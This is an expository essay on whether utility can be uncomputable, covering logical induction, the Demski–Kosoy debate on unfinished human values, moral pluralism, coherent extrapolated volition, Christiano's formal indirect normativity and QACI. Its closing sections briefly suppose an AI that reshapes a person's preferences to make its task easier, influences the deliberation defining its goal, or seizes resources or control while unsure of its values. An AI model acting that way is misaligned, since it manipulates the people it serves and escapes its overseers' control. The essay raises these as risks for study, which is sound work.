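The procedure eventually decides every sentence. Its choices are consistent with arithmetic because every conjunction it forms has a positive limiting price, and anything that arithmetic refutes has a limiting price of 0. If the limit were computable, these choices would therefore form a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. The Gödel-Rosser theorem, J. Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, shows that no such extension exists, so the limit is uncomputable.

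The limit is also uncomputable for a second reason, which doesn't depend on arithmetic. The language can include symbols b₁, b₂ and so on that appear in none of the theory's axioms, with each standing for a bit of some observed sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the limit gives every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has under Solomonoff's prior. The limit therefore learns to predict every computable sequence, which no computable predictor does, by Putnam's 1963 argument. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, the limit also gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete extensions of Peano arithmetic.

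In the terms of the first section, the limit is limit-computable and the daily prices are the successive guesses. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. Then the limit could be computed to any accuracy by running the prices until that day. The limit isn't computable, so no such program exists, and the reasoner can't know in general how far its prices are from their limits.

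### Utility as a number nobody has worked out

A formula can define a number without anyone calculating it, as "x² = 9 and x > 0" defines 3. A logically uncertain variable is a number defined in this way, by a formula that the theory proves to fit exactly one number. Garrabrant and colleagues consider variables between 0 and 1. On day n, the inductor's expectation of such a variable X is the average of n prices:

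Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")]

If the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" on day 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation of X is their average, 2.4/4 = 0.6. These expectations converge, and in the limit the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes treating an agent's utility, U, as a logically uncertain variable. The agent keeps an expectation of U and can revise it in any way that doesn't make the agent too easy to exploit, without ever evaluating a function on worlds. In the limit, U does become a function of worlds, because every complete extension of the theory settles whether U exceeds any given fraction. But the agent uses only the daily prices, which a program can calculate.

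This proposal still needs a finished formula for U. In the discussion below the post, Demski describes a looser arrangement in which information about utility can arrive at any time and in any form, such as a judgement about a hypothetical case or a general principle. Traders make money by working out what this information implies for other prices. Traders who are consistently wrong lose their money and therefore their influence.

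Demski suggests that traders could either bet on whether U falls in a certain range, as in the formula above, or buy shares that pay the value of U. Conditional contracts make it possible to compare actions. For example, a trader might agree to buy a share of U for 0.6, with the deal void unless the agent pulls a lever. The price of such a contract is the expected utility of pulling the lever.

Trade then enforces Jeffrey's averaging formula. Suppose rain has a price of 0.5, and U costs 0.2 conditional on rain and 0.8 conditional on dry weather. An unconditional share of U should then cost 0.5. If it costs 0.6, a trader can sell one share, buy both conditional contracts, and spend 0.3 on 0.6 shares of "dry". In rain, the trader receives 0.6 from the sale and pays 0.2 for U and 0.3 for the "dry" shares. In dry weather, the trader receives 0.6 from the sale and 0.6 from the "dry" shares, and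 pays 0.8 for U and 0.3 for those shares. Either way, the U the trader receives covers the U owed, and the trader gains 0.1.

If the agent receives rewards, the market can pay them out to holders of U shares in instalments, discounted for delay. The market can also run without payouts. Demski compares the shares in such a market to collector's items, which have a price because people expect to be able to resell them. The argument for convergence still holds because it relied only on resale. A trader could profit from endless swings in the price of U even if nobody ever learned what U was. The trades that enforce Jeffrey's formula also still work. But without payouts, nothing outside the market corrects the prices, so they can converge and be consistent with each other without being accurate.

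Payouts don't correct every mistake either. One commenter asked who gets the money when two traders disagree about whether to pull the lever. Demski answered that their conditional contracts determine this, but only for the action the agent takes. If leaving the lever alone is badly underpriced, the agent may always pull it, and the traders who keep that price too low lose nothing because their contracts are all voided. Demski thinks the feedback may be enough for learning under certain assumptions, and that people could also judge the actions the agent didn't take.

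The theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues don't cover all of this sketch. They describe their algorithm as a method of induction that makes no decisions, not even about which questions to consider. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise introduces logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### One share, three programs

The earlier example of an uncomputable preference, a payment for a program that halts, shows what the market can and can't learn. Suppose a share pays 1 if a given program ever halts and 0 if it runs forever.

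| Program | True reward | Price settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Counts to a trillion and halts | 1 | 1 |
| Searches for an odd number divisible by 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic | 0, if arithmetic is consistent | A number strictly between 0 and 1 |

If a program halts, its whole run can be written out as a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts. Once the deductive process releases that proof, the share is worth 1 in every remaining world and its price approaches 1. If the program belongs to an easily recognised family of halting programs, the price may be close to 1 long before then.

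The second program never halts, and the proof is short: every number divisible by 4 is even. After the proof appears, the share is worth nothing in any remaining world, so its price approaches 0.

The third program lists all proofs in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one that ends in a contradiction. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the program runs forever. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency. It also doesn't prove that the program halts. By non-dogmatism, the price therefore settles between 0 and 1, and the share remains overpriced forever.

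For any computable deadline, such as 2ⁿ steps on day n, the claim that this program halts by then is false, and a proof in arithmetic can refute it by tracing the program for that many steps. By the timeliness results, the inductor's probability for that claim approaches 0, yet it keeps a positive probability that the program will halt eventually. These probabilities are consistent because some worlds resemble the nonstandard models in the procrastination puzzle, and in those worlds the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

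The trial-and-error method from the first section, which answers "no" until the program halts, gives the right final answer in all three cases, but a logical inductor can't copy it. If the price of the third share fell to its true value of 0, a trader could accumulate cheap shares that would be worth a large amount in the nonstandard worlds. The trader would then count as exploiting the market, even though the shares would never pay out. The criterion therefore forbids the correct price, which is a real drawback of judging traders by every world the theorems allow.

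Garrabrant and colleagues explain the point using a property that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. As a reasoner sees more instances of a true generalisation, such as "the program is still running after x steps", its belief in the generalisation should approach certainty. No computable method can have this property for all such generalisations and also have probabilities that are coherent in the limit. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that a computable method with this property cannot satisfy even a very weak form of coherence if it must also avoid dogmatism. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of the third share goes to 0, but the same problem arises for a program that searches for contradictions in the stronger theory.

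Nobody can reliably tell from the price which of the three cases applies. A price of 0.3 on day one million is compatible with all of them. As one commenter proposed, an agent choosing between several programs can still stop on any day and pick the one with the highest price. If two programs provably have the same output, their prices converge to the same number, so the agent won't indefinitely favour one of them by a fixed amount.

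### Different inductors, different limits

The theory doesn't determine the limiting prices of undecided sentences. An inductor with the extra symbols b₁, b₂ and so on shows this. Its limit, like Solomonoff's prior, gives every string of zeros, however long, more than some fixed positive probability. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so for large n some other string must be less probable than the string of n zeros.

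If we relabel the sentences so that these two strings change places, the relabelled prices also form a logical inductor over the same theory, because the axioms don't mention the new symbols. Any trader that exploited the relabelled prices could exploit the original ones by relabelling its orders. The two inductors agree in the limit on every theorem, but they settle on different probabilities for "the first n symbols are all false".

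This may be tolerable for beliefs, since any prior leaves some freedom of this kind and further observations can reduce its influence, but it matters more for values. If neither the theory nor the evidence settles U, its limiting price depends on how much money each trader had at the start. The agent's values still converge, but two agents with the same axioms and evidence may converge to different values without either making an exploitable mistake. Theorems about markets cannot establish whether reflection on human values has the same freedom, because that depends on facts about people.

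### Coherent procrastination without end

Demski's original button causes an inductor no trouble, since any doubt about a later press is enough to make the agent press now.

Non-dogmatism also ensures that an agent using an inductor's prices as its probabilities eventually presses when pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is worth −10. Suppose the agent never pressed. Peano arithmetic then couldn't prove that it would press some day, so the price of that claim would settle below 1, say at 0.99. Waiting would be worth at most 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Pressing is worth more than that from day 6 on, so the agent would press once the price was close enough to its limit, which contradicts the assumption.

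This argument works because the gain from waiting shrinks to zero. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski warns that if procrastination has a real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing forever. Suppose pressing is worth 2 before a certain program halts and 10 afterwards, and never pressing is still worth −10. The agent plans to press as soon as the program halts. If it assigns probability 0.8 to the program halting, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is more than the 2 from pressing now. If the program never halts and the probability stays at 0.8 or above, the agent waits forever and gets −10.

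Every logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has such programs. For each number N, consider a program that calculates the inductor's prices from day N on and halts on the first day that the price of "this program halts" is below 0.8. (Standard methods allow a program to refer to its own text.) Suppose all these programs halted. Then "program N halts" would be a theorem for every N, so by the timeliness results its price would stay above 0.8 from day N on, for all large enough N. But then those programs would never halt, a contradiction. So at least one of them runs forever, and the price of its halting never drops below 0.8 from its starting day on. An agent that encounters this program on that day or later will wait for it forever.

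The agent's belief that it will stop procrastinating is wrong but logically consistent, and Demski compares it to a belief in nonstandard numbers. The agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can, but he regards that kind of reasoning as necessarily fallible. Its builders might still object strongly to its behaviour, and Demski leaves open how their feedback could prevent the mistake.

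## Two outlooks to reconcile: the argument that values are never finished

In the comments on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski compared human values to a logical inductor while discussing with Kosoy what a person's preferences are about. People don't judge a day at the beach in terms of quarks, so both preferred descriptions that contain ordinary things such as people and tables. Demski granted that a machine might imitate human judgement well enough by weighing many hypotheses about what people value, each in its own terms. But he suspected that no single hypothesis would capture how people switch between descriptions of the world when they judge what is good.

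Kosoy didn't see what this switching could be. If she cares about people, she said, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is, which has many adjustable parameters and perhaps a fuzzy boundary. And if someone hesitates between several hypotheses, a weighted mixture of them is itself a hypothesis.

Demski answered with the example of someone who sees value both in the terms of classical economics and in those of what he called the "hippie" ontology. (An ontology is the set of objects and properties an agent uses to describe the world.) The two outlooks are largely about different things, and this person wants to do justice to both.

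The following example, which is not Demski's, illustrates the difficulty. A company offers to buy a village's spring and bottle the water. The economic outlook deals with individuals, what they own and what they would pay. The hippie outlook deals with the atmosphere of a place and whether people live in harmony with it and one another. Every villager would gain from the sale in economic terms, but the village gathers at the spring, and a fence would ruin it as a gathering place. One villager takes both outlooks seriously and has to decide how to vote.

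### Why a mixture or an intersection is not enough

Suppose the villager gives the economic outlook a weight of 0.6 and the hippie outlook 0.4. The sale is worth 10 in the first and −20 in the second. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she should vote against the sale. But the units are arbitrary. If she measures the hippie values in units four times as large, −20 becomes −5, the sum becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and she should vote for the sale. She needs an exchange rate between the two scales, and neither outlook contains one.

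A mixture also misdescribes her state of mind if the weights are probabilities, because it then implies that one outlook is correct, while she thinks that each is right about something. If the weights are degrees of importance instead, she has to decide how important each outlook is, which is the question she started with.

An intersection keeps only the possibilities that both outlooks allow. Demski thinks this is closer to what she needs, because outlooks about different things can both be true. For example, the company may pay and the spring may also lose its atmosphere. But he adds that an intersection "won't be right either". In the village, one reason is that she would learn from a joint description what will happen but not how good it would be. Another is that the outlooks may contradict each other where they cover the same subject. If on the first outlook the spring is worth exactly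 what people would pay to keep it, and on the second its worth has nothing to do with payment, no possibility satisfies both.

So she has to reinterpret something. She might decide that "harmony" means trust between neighbours, which an economist could try to measure. Or she might decide that what people will pay shows only part of what they care about. Demski calls this philosophical work and sees no reason to assume it ever ends.

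### The argument in steps

Demski presents the argument as an intuition, and as only part of his reason for allowing uncomputable preferences. In full, it runs as follows:

1. People value things under several outlooks, which speak of different entities.
2. No formal operation on these outlooks, such as mixing or intersecting them, produces the values a person should end up with. That takes philosophical work.
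3. There is no reason to assume that this work ever ends.
4. There is therefore no reason to assume that a person's values will ever be a function of some particular set of entities.
5. A theory of rational agents should therefore allow preferences that no program could compute from a complete description of the world.

Another of Demski's examples for the claim about several outlooks is beauty that doesn't depend on an observer. Someone may want beautiful things to exist even if nobody ever sees them, and it is unclear which objects have this beauty. Kosoy suspects that this preference is ill-defined, and asks what a "thing" is and what it means for a thing to exist. She can imagine an agent that values wild nature, if "wild nature" is among the terms in which it innately describes the world. She can even imagine one that wants certain computations to produce results with a mathematical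 property we might call beauty. She can't make sense of anything more abstract, and asks for an example as simple as an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible.

A sunset on a lifeless planet might count as beautiful because a human visitor would enjoy it, or because its colours form a certain pattern. The two readings can conflict, for example over a pattern in ultraviolet light, which people can't see. A program could in principle apply either one. The person who values unseen beauty hasn't chosen between them, but that doesn't suggest that the one she would choose is uncomputable. Kosoy's objection therefore weakens the example as evidence for uncomputable preferences. It does less damage to the claim that values are unfinished, because a person with unfinished values would probably have ill-defined wishes.

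Demski and Kosoy agree more than one might expect about the need for philosophical work. Like Demski, Kosoy sees no reason to think that a natural mathematical formalism would reconcile economists with hippies. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell made a broader claim, that nobody can codify what virtue requires. He argued that however carefully someone writes rules for acting well, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. In his view, a kind person sees what a situation calls for rather than deducing it from a principle she could state.

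McDowell's claim concerns principles that people can state and follow, while computability concerns programs. A program might reproduce a kind person's judgements without containing any principle that people could use. People can also define Chaitin's constant in a few lines, though no program can compute it. McDowell supports his claim with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. Even here, he argues, nothing in the pupil's mind works like rails that guarantee the right continuation. But adding 2 is computable, so an argument that applies to it can't show that virtue is uncomputable. If human brains are computable, then a program could do philosophical work, even if nobody can reduce that work to rules.

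### Endless work with a computable result

The third step, that we have no reason to expect an end, is false for some minds. A mind with a fixed, finite memory that receives no new information has only finitely many possible states. If each state determines the next, the mind must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. It may deliberate forever, but a program could find everything it will ever conclude by simulating it until the first repetition. To keep producing something new, the mind must either receive new information or expand its memory, as a community does when it adds to its libraries.

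Suppose generations of villagers go on forever revising one number between 0 and 1, the weight that atmosphere should have against money. The first revision changes it by 1/4, the next by 1/8, the next by 1/16 and so on, up or down as the arguments require. If a program can carry out the revisions, the final weight is a computable number, like pi, even though the revisions never end. The program can compute it to any requested precision because, after each revision, all the remaining ones together can't change the weight by more than that revision did.

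The result would be uncomputable only if the revisions left an error that no program could bound. This would happen, for example, if the villagers started with a weight of 0 and added 1/2ᵏ whenever they found that the k-th program in a list of all programs halts. The final weight would then be uncomputable, like Chaitin's constant. The fifth step of Demski's argument similarly requires moral revisions to encode a question that no program can answer, and nothing in the example of the two outlooks suggests that they do.

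Values aren't uncomputable just because people don't know how much their views will still change. Suppose the villagers ask only whether to sell, change their minds several times, and then never change them again. Their final answer is yes or no, so one of two very short programs prints it, even if nobody can tell which. A program can also contain the answers to any finite list of such questions. Uncomputability arises only when there are infinitely many questions, or when someone wants a number to unlimited precision. A utility function on infinite worlds has infinitely many inputs, so it can be uncomputable, but people will have asked only finitely many moral questions by any given date.

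The weight may also never converge, even if the revisions keep getting smaller. Suppose it starts at 0 and the revisions have sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The villagers raise the weight until another increase would take it above 1, then lower it until another decrease would take it below 0, then raise it again. The first four passes across the scale take 2, 4, 11 and 30 revisions. Because each revision is smaller than the last, the villagers' views seem to be settling. But the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so every pass ends and the weight moves back and forth between the two ends of the scale forever. There is no final weight for a program to compute or fail to compute. In this case values would be further from settled than Demski's comparison implies, because the prices of a logical inductor always converge.

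### Concepts that nobody had before

The villagers' scale stayed the same, but philosophical work can also change the questions. Until Georges Cuvier made the case for extinction in the 1790s, many naturalists doubted that a species could die out. Someone who had never considered extinction couldn't want to prevent it.

A defender of utility functions on worlds can reply that the last dodo was dead whether or not anyone had the concept of extinction, and that a complete physical description of the world would have included its death. On this view, new concepts help people discover what value their utility function assigns to such a world.

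Demski resists this reply in another part of the discussion. A commenter had proposed that people attach utility to their models of the world, not to arrangements of quarks. Demski found that more sensible, but argued that such models are never complete, because someone can always imagine adding a kind of fact the model didn't mention. For example, people added atoms and quarks to their picture of the world without having to change the rest of it. For Demski, even "and there is nothing else" is one more claim a person can add to a description, so it doesn't show that the description was already complete.

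If that is right, a utility function has no final list of entities to take as its input. This supports the fourth step of his argument but doesn't establish the fifth. If a program could generate every concept that people will ever use, we could define complete worlds in that vocabulary and ask whether utility is computable on them. Otherwise, nobody can specify the function's inputs in advance, and the question of whether it is computable doesn't yet have a definite meaning.

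New concepts can also change the value of things that people could already describe. Suppose a woman gives a restaurant dinner a desirability of 6. Then she starts to think about how farmers treat their animals, and she now gives the dinner 6 if the meat comes from a humane farm and −4 if it comes from a cruel one. She thinks the two equally likely, so by Jeffrey's averaging formula the dinner is now worth 1. If she had only described the dinner in more detail, the two values would still average 6, so she has revised her earlier value. Jeffrey's formula requires her values to fit together at any one time, but it doesn't specify when she should revise them in this way.

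Some apparent changes of this kind are really changes of belief. One participant in the discussion had heard others say that reflecting on population ethics changed their utility functions and made them care about the far future. But in his own case, fiction had made future civilisations feel real and achievable, and that had changed much of what he did. If the woman in the restaurant hadn't known how farmers treat animals, her utility function may have been the same all along. That explanation fails if she knew all the facts and only came to think that they mattered more.

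In a later comment on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski separated the claim that utilities can attach directly to propositions from the claim that the utility function behind them may be uncomputable. The argument from philosophical work mainly supports the first claim. A person who is still adding to her concepts can value the propositions she already understands without waiting for a complete list.

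### What corrects moral reflection

Demski says that logical induction never arrives at a finished Bayesian probability function, "even if it gets closer over time". It gets closer partly because theorems correct it, and theorems are permanent and don't depend on its prices. Moral reflection has no obvious equivalent. Judgements about particular cases aren't permanent, because people withdraw them, sometimes rightly, as when they stop regarding slavery as natural. Experience can teach people that a policy causes misery, but not how much misery matters compared with other things.

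The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a possible source of correction in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He describes ethics as a social technology. Our ancestors lived in small groups that depended on cooperation, and their failures to respond to one another's needs kept causing conflict. They introduced rules to reduce these failures, and later generations have extended and revised the rules. A change is progress if it helps ethics serve its function better. Kitcher thinks ethics gains new functions as it develops, so the project is never finished.

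The problems of living together come from outside the moral code, as theorems come from outside the inductor, but they depend partly on which code people adopt. A society that introduces private property will have to deal with theft and inheritance, and one without it will have other troubles. Two societies may therefore face different problems because of their earlier choices, whereas two inductors over the same theory can receive the same theorems.

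Kitcher's reason for thinking that ethics is unfinished is also unrelated to computation. He measures moral progress by the problems people have solved, not by their distance from a final moral truth, just as engineers can improve bridges without approaching a perfect bridge. Each generation's code might be short enough to write on a page. But in his view the successive codes don't approach a final one, so there is no limit that could be computable or uncomputable.

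An inductor's prices also converge because its algorithm leaves no efficient trader a way to profit from endless swings. Long reflection doesn't by itself make values converge. A society can alternate between strict and lenient punishment for centuries without anyone being able to profit from the swings. A trader who buys low and sells high must also sell the same share it bought. If a society's idea of justice has changed in the meantime, "this punishment is just" may no longer be the same claim.

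Moral views might still correct one another. Queloz examines this possibility in connection with language models in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true statements are all connected while lies don't fit in. Queloz calls a body of truths systematic if they are consistent with one another and many follow from others.

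He illustrates the benefit with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains one cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone has lost the information that the cross isn't in the right-hand column. She can recover it if she knows that there is exactly one cross, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. Connections between truths can also expose errors. Witnesses who invent a consistent story are likely to contradict something that a thorough detective finds out independently, and the detective can then reconsider everything they said.

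Queloz doubts that truths about value are connected in this way. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are several distinct values, which often conflict. Even one person's values can conflict, as truthfulness and kindness do, so that she can't fully honour one without some loss to the other. Pluralists add that there is often no common unit for measuring the loss. People can still have good reasons for choosing one value over another in a particular case, but no general formula supplies those reasons.

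This matters for the market Demski envisages, in which traders make money by working out what one judgement implies for others. If the pluralists are right, the villager's verdict on the spring may imply little about the next case, so the traders have less information to use. Demski also assumes that there is an appropriate way to combine the values of the two outlooks, even if nobody ever finishes finding it. Williams thought it a "deep error" to suppose that people can unite everything desirable into a harmonious whole without loss. On his view, the villager may never find such a way, and some of her conflict may remain however long she thinks.

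A lack of system is again different from uncomputability. A finite list of unrelated verdicts has no system, but a program can store it. The truths of arithmetic are consistent and closely connected, yet no program can decide all of them. Pluralism is more of a threat to the assumption that a person has a utility function at all. If two options are so different that neither is better and they aren't equally good, her ranking has a gap, and assigning a single number to each option can't represent it. Pluralism alone doesn't imply such gaps because, as Queloz points out, people can compare things without a common unit.

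### Different starting points

Even if each person's moral reflection converges, different people may reach different conclusions, as two logical inductors can on questions their theory leaves open. This can happen even when every step is computable.

Suppose two villagers each start by giving atmosphere a weight of 0.5. They hear the same endless series of arguments in pairs, one for a weight of 1 and one for a weight of 0. In each pair, the first villager hears the case for atmosphere first and the second hears the case for money first. Their views harden as they listen, so the first argument moves each villager halfway towards its conclusion, the second a quarter of the way, the third an eighth, and so on. The first villager's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then to about 0.56 and 0.62, and settles near 0.58. The second villager's weight settles near 0.42. A program can compute both limits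 to any precision.

"The weight that reflection would arrive at" therefore refers to a definite number only once someone specifies the starting point and the order of the arguments. That choice may itself be a question of value. A villager who wants to follow her own reflection can start from her current views, though she still has to decide which arguments to hear first. A village that wants one policy for everybody has a harder problem, because the villagers' disagreement doesn't show that any of them reasoned badly. It would have to vote, bargain or find some other fair way to combine their conclusions.

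### Preferences that change over time

Kosoy's main reply is that Demski's example mixes two questions. The first is what preferences an ideal agent can have if it plans for the long term, and she says her own theory gives a good answer to that, or at least a good first approximation. The second is what preferences humans have. Because humans are only partly coherent, she would model their preferences as changing over time. An AI would then have to learn from evidence how they change, and she doesn't expect this to follow from mathematical principles of rationality.

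This reply is strong. Demski wants his theory to cover all coherent preferences so that it won't exclude any that humans have. But if human preferences are only partly coherent, even the broadest theory of coherent preferences may fail to describe them. Kosoy's approach also explains the villager's behaviour without an uncomputable function. The villager may care more about money after a bad harvest and more about atmosphere after a festival. Her preferences at any moment may be simple, and a model could predict how they will change without assuming that they approach a limit.

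Kosoy's approach doesn't require anyone to write these preferences down. When Demski objected that a model of what a person is would not be easy to write out, Kosoy agreed and said she had meant only that something like it clearly exists. Both therefore expect human values to be very hard to specify, but they disagree about whether a definite function already exists for a specification to capture.

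A model of how preferences change doesn't settle which preferences an AI should serve. Suppose the villager comes to favour the sale, either after a year of talks with her neighbours or after a year of the company's advertising. An accurate model would predict the change in both cases, but it wouldn't show why one deserves more respect than the other. An AI that served her latest preferences could make its task easier by changing them. Its builders therefore need a standard for telling an improvement from mere influence. They could try to write one down, or defer to what the villager would accept if she had the time and knowledge to think it through.

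## Values defined as the result of idealised deliberation

An AI that defers to what the villager would accept after enough thought needs to know what counts as enough. Since 2004 researchers have proposed several definitions, some in ordinary prose and some in mathematical notation. Each defines what is good as the result of a process, usually a long deliberation, that nobody can carry out in full, so the AI would have to act on its best guess about the result.

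### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Harder cases require predicting what Fred would want after much larger changes than learning one fact. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that makes this prediction the dynamic.

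He proposes that a powerful AI should start by carrying out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It covers only matters where the predictions converge and people's wishes agree. People's own standards also shape the prediction. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the prediction leaves out the murder.

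Yudkowsky doesn't specify the dynamic, so we can't tell whether this volition is computable. He requires the first version to be well defined "in an engineering sense", so the AI would run an actual program on an approximate model of people's minds. But he doesn't say when the imagined growing-up ends, and he mentions a possible loop, in which the AI looks at the future to decide how to act while its actions shape that future. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

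He expects the AI to be unsure of the result and suggests three rough measures of how unsure. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when a person wouldn't want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today.

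As these grow, the AI should become reluctant to promote anything, though it may still prevent things. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, or shut itself down rather than guess.

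Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decided that the first AI need not contain his detailed rules for weighing agreement against disagreement, because those rules might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the restriction to shared wishes. For example, nearly everybody might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else.

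### A person with an unlimited computer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a goal through a process that would discover it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea precise. He claimed that, as far as he knew, the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

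Christiano also posted a short summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, which drew a long discussion. The definition uses a mathematical description H of one person's brain and an idealised computer T with unlimited time and memory. In the imagined situation, the person sits at T's terminal. She would probably begin by making herself a pleasant place to live and some colleagues to work with, either copies of herself or simulations of other people. Together they deliberate for as long as they need and then output a single number, which is the AI's utility.

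Christiano's definition has the group produce a single number, although a utility function normally takes a world as its input. The group can simulate the AI and its surroundings and make the number depend on how the AI behaves. The AI then tries to behave so that the number is high. The definition thus lets the group decide what kind of thing utility should apply to.

H and T are ordinary mathematical objects. Christiano says T could be a Turing machine or a version of Python with unlimited memory. If the group ever outputs a number, someone with enough time could find it by running the simulation. However, the person might accidentally start a calculation that never ends, in which case there would be no number. T could interrupt anything that runs for more than a million years, but Christiano eventually wants the person to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a fixed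 limit.

One commenter suggested giving T an instruction that reports whether any given program halts. The person could then avoid endless calculations, but no computer could carry out the process any more, even with unlimited time. The commenter thought this would make the AI's task only slightly harder, because the AI was never going to run the process anyway.

### Acting on a number that nobody has worked out

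*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, compares Christiano's utility to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and hard to compute exactly. The comparison can be taken further. The prime number theorem gives a simple estimate of that number, N/ln N with N = 2^(2^100), which is accurate to about one part in 10^30. But nobody today can do better than chance at guessing whether the number is odd or even. An AI could act sensibly on Christiano's definition if the result of the deliberation is as predictable as the number's approximate size, but it would have no basis for choosing what to do if the result is as hard to predict as whether the number is odd or even.

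Christiano expects some of the group's conclusions to be predictable. If the AI can reason at least as well as people can, it will avoid whatever people suspect the group would condemn, such as torture.

A commenter challenged this with a variation on the definition. Suppose the description of the brain comes from scan data, and we replace the data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice identifies the data but that no one could feasibly use to recover them. We then instruct T to recover the data by trying every possibility. This defines the same number as before, and we could still say that torture is probably bad by its standard, but the AI can no longer work that out from the formula. What an agent can know about a quantity therefore depends on how the definition describes it, and the grades of computability in the first section don't measure this.

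Christiano replied that the AI could borrow people's models of one another, or simply ask. His critic wondered what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. That objection seems weaker than the first, because people answer each other's questions about torture without a formal definition. But the AI would have to recognise that the people it meets are evidence about a mathematical object, and Christiano doubted whether existing decision theories would let it do so.

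Demski's proposal to treat utility as a logically uncertain variable fits this case well. If the deliberation ends, a complete record of it amounts to a proof of the result, so a logical inductor's expectation eventually becomes correct. Suppose instead that it never ends, and that the definition then sets the utility to 0. If the theory can't prove that the deliberation never ends, the inductor will always give some probability to it producing an output, as it did for the program that searches for contradictions in arithmetic. In practice the AI must act long before either limit matters, so how well it acts depends on the quality of its early guesses.

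The participants also worried about what the AI would do while it was unsure. One pointed out that it might consume the universe for the computing power it needs to find the answer. Another thought that an AI able to see the value of taking over the world could probably also see the value of doing so without destroying it. This participant worried more that the AI would never manage to do anything. Another danger is that the AI might influence the imagined group, since the group may think about the AI and the AI may predict the group's thoughts. One participant proposed that the group take no input from the AI until the group understands how to do so safely.

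### Judging an endless world

The more common kind of definition makes utility a function of worlds. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a world's utility is how good the writer would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. Whether this function is computable depends on a detail of the definition.

Suppose a reviewer, whom a program can simulate, reads the endless record of a world from the beginning, thinks for as long as she likes, writes down a number and stops. If she stops for every possible world, she reads only finitely many bits each time. Her utility function is therefore computable, and by the arguments of the first section it is also continuous and bounded. This means she can't have Demski's preference about the button, which is discontinuous.

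Now suppose that she never stops, and that we define the utility as the limit of her successive verdicts. Her verdicts can follow the program from the button example, which switches from −10 to 10 at the first press, in which case the limit is Demski's function. Defining utility by this limit therefore allows some uncomputable preferences that defining it by her final verdict would exclude. If she eventually stops, even after a trillion years, her utility function is still computable.

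### A question that nobody asked

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, replaces the unlimited computer with an event in our own world. Somebody stores a question in a computer file, and after some interval a file with an answer appears. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, express this as a mathematical definition, which works roughly as follows:

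1. Consider every hypothesis about how the universe began and how it develops, with more weight on simpler ones.
2. In each, locate the question file, with the help of two large bodies of data, one from before the question and one from after it.
3. Find a rule that replaces the contents of the file with any other text of the same length and keeps the rest of the world as it was.
4. Insert a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", and look in the resulting future for an answer with a matching digital signature.
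5. Interpret the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each available action a score between 0 and 1.
6. Combine the scores from all the hypotheses, either by averaging them or by a bargaining rule.

The AI then takes the action that it guesses has the highest score.

One part of this, the measure of simplicity, is computable. Leake and Persson suggest a sum over programs i and numbers of steps n. If program i has |i| bits and its tape shows a given string after n steps, it adds 1/(2^|i| · (n + 1))² to that string's weight. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable because a program may run for any length of time before it prints something that matters. In Leake and Persson's sum, all steps after the first million, across all programs, add only about two millionths, so a computer can calculate the weight of any string to any precision.

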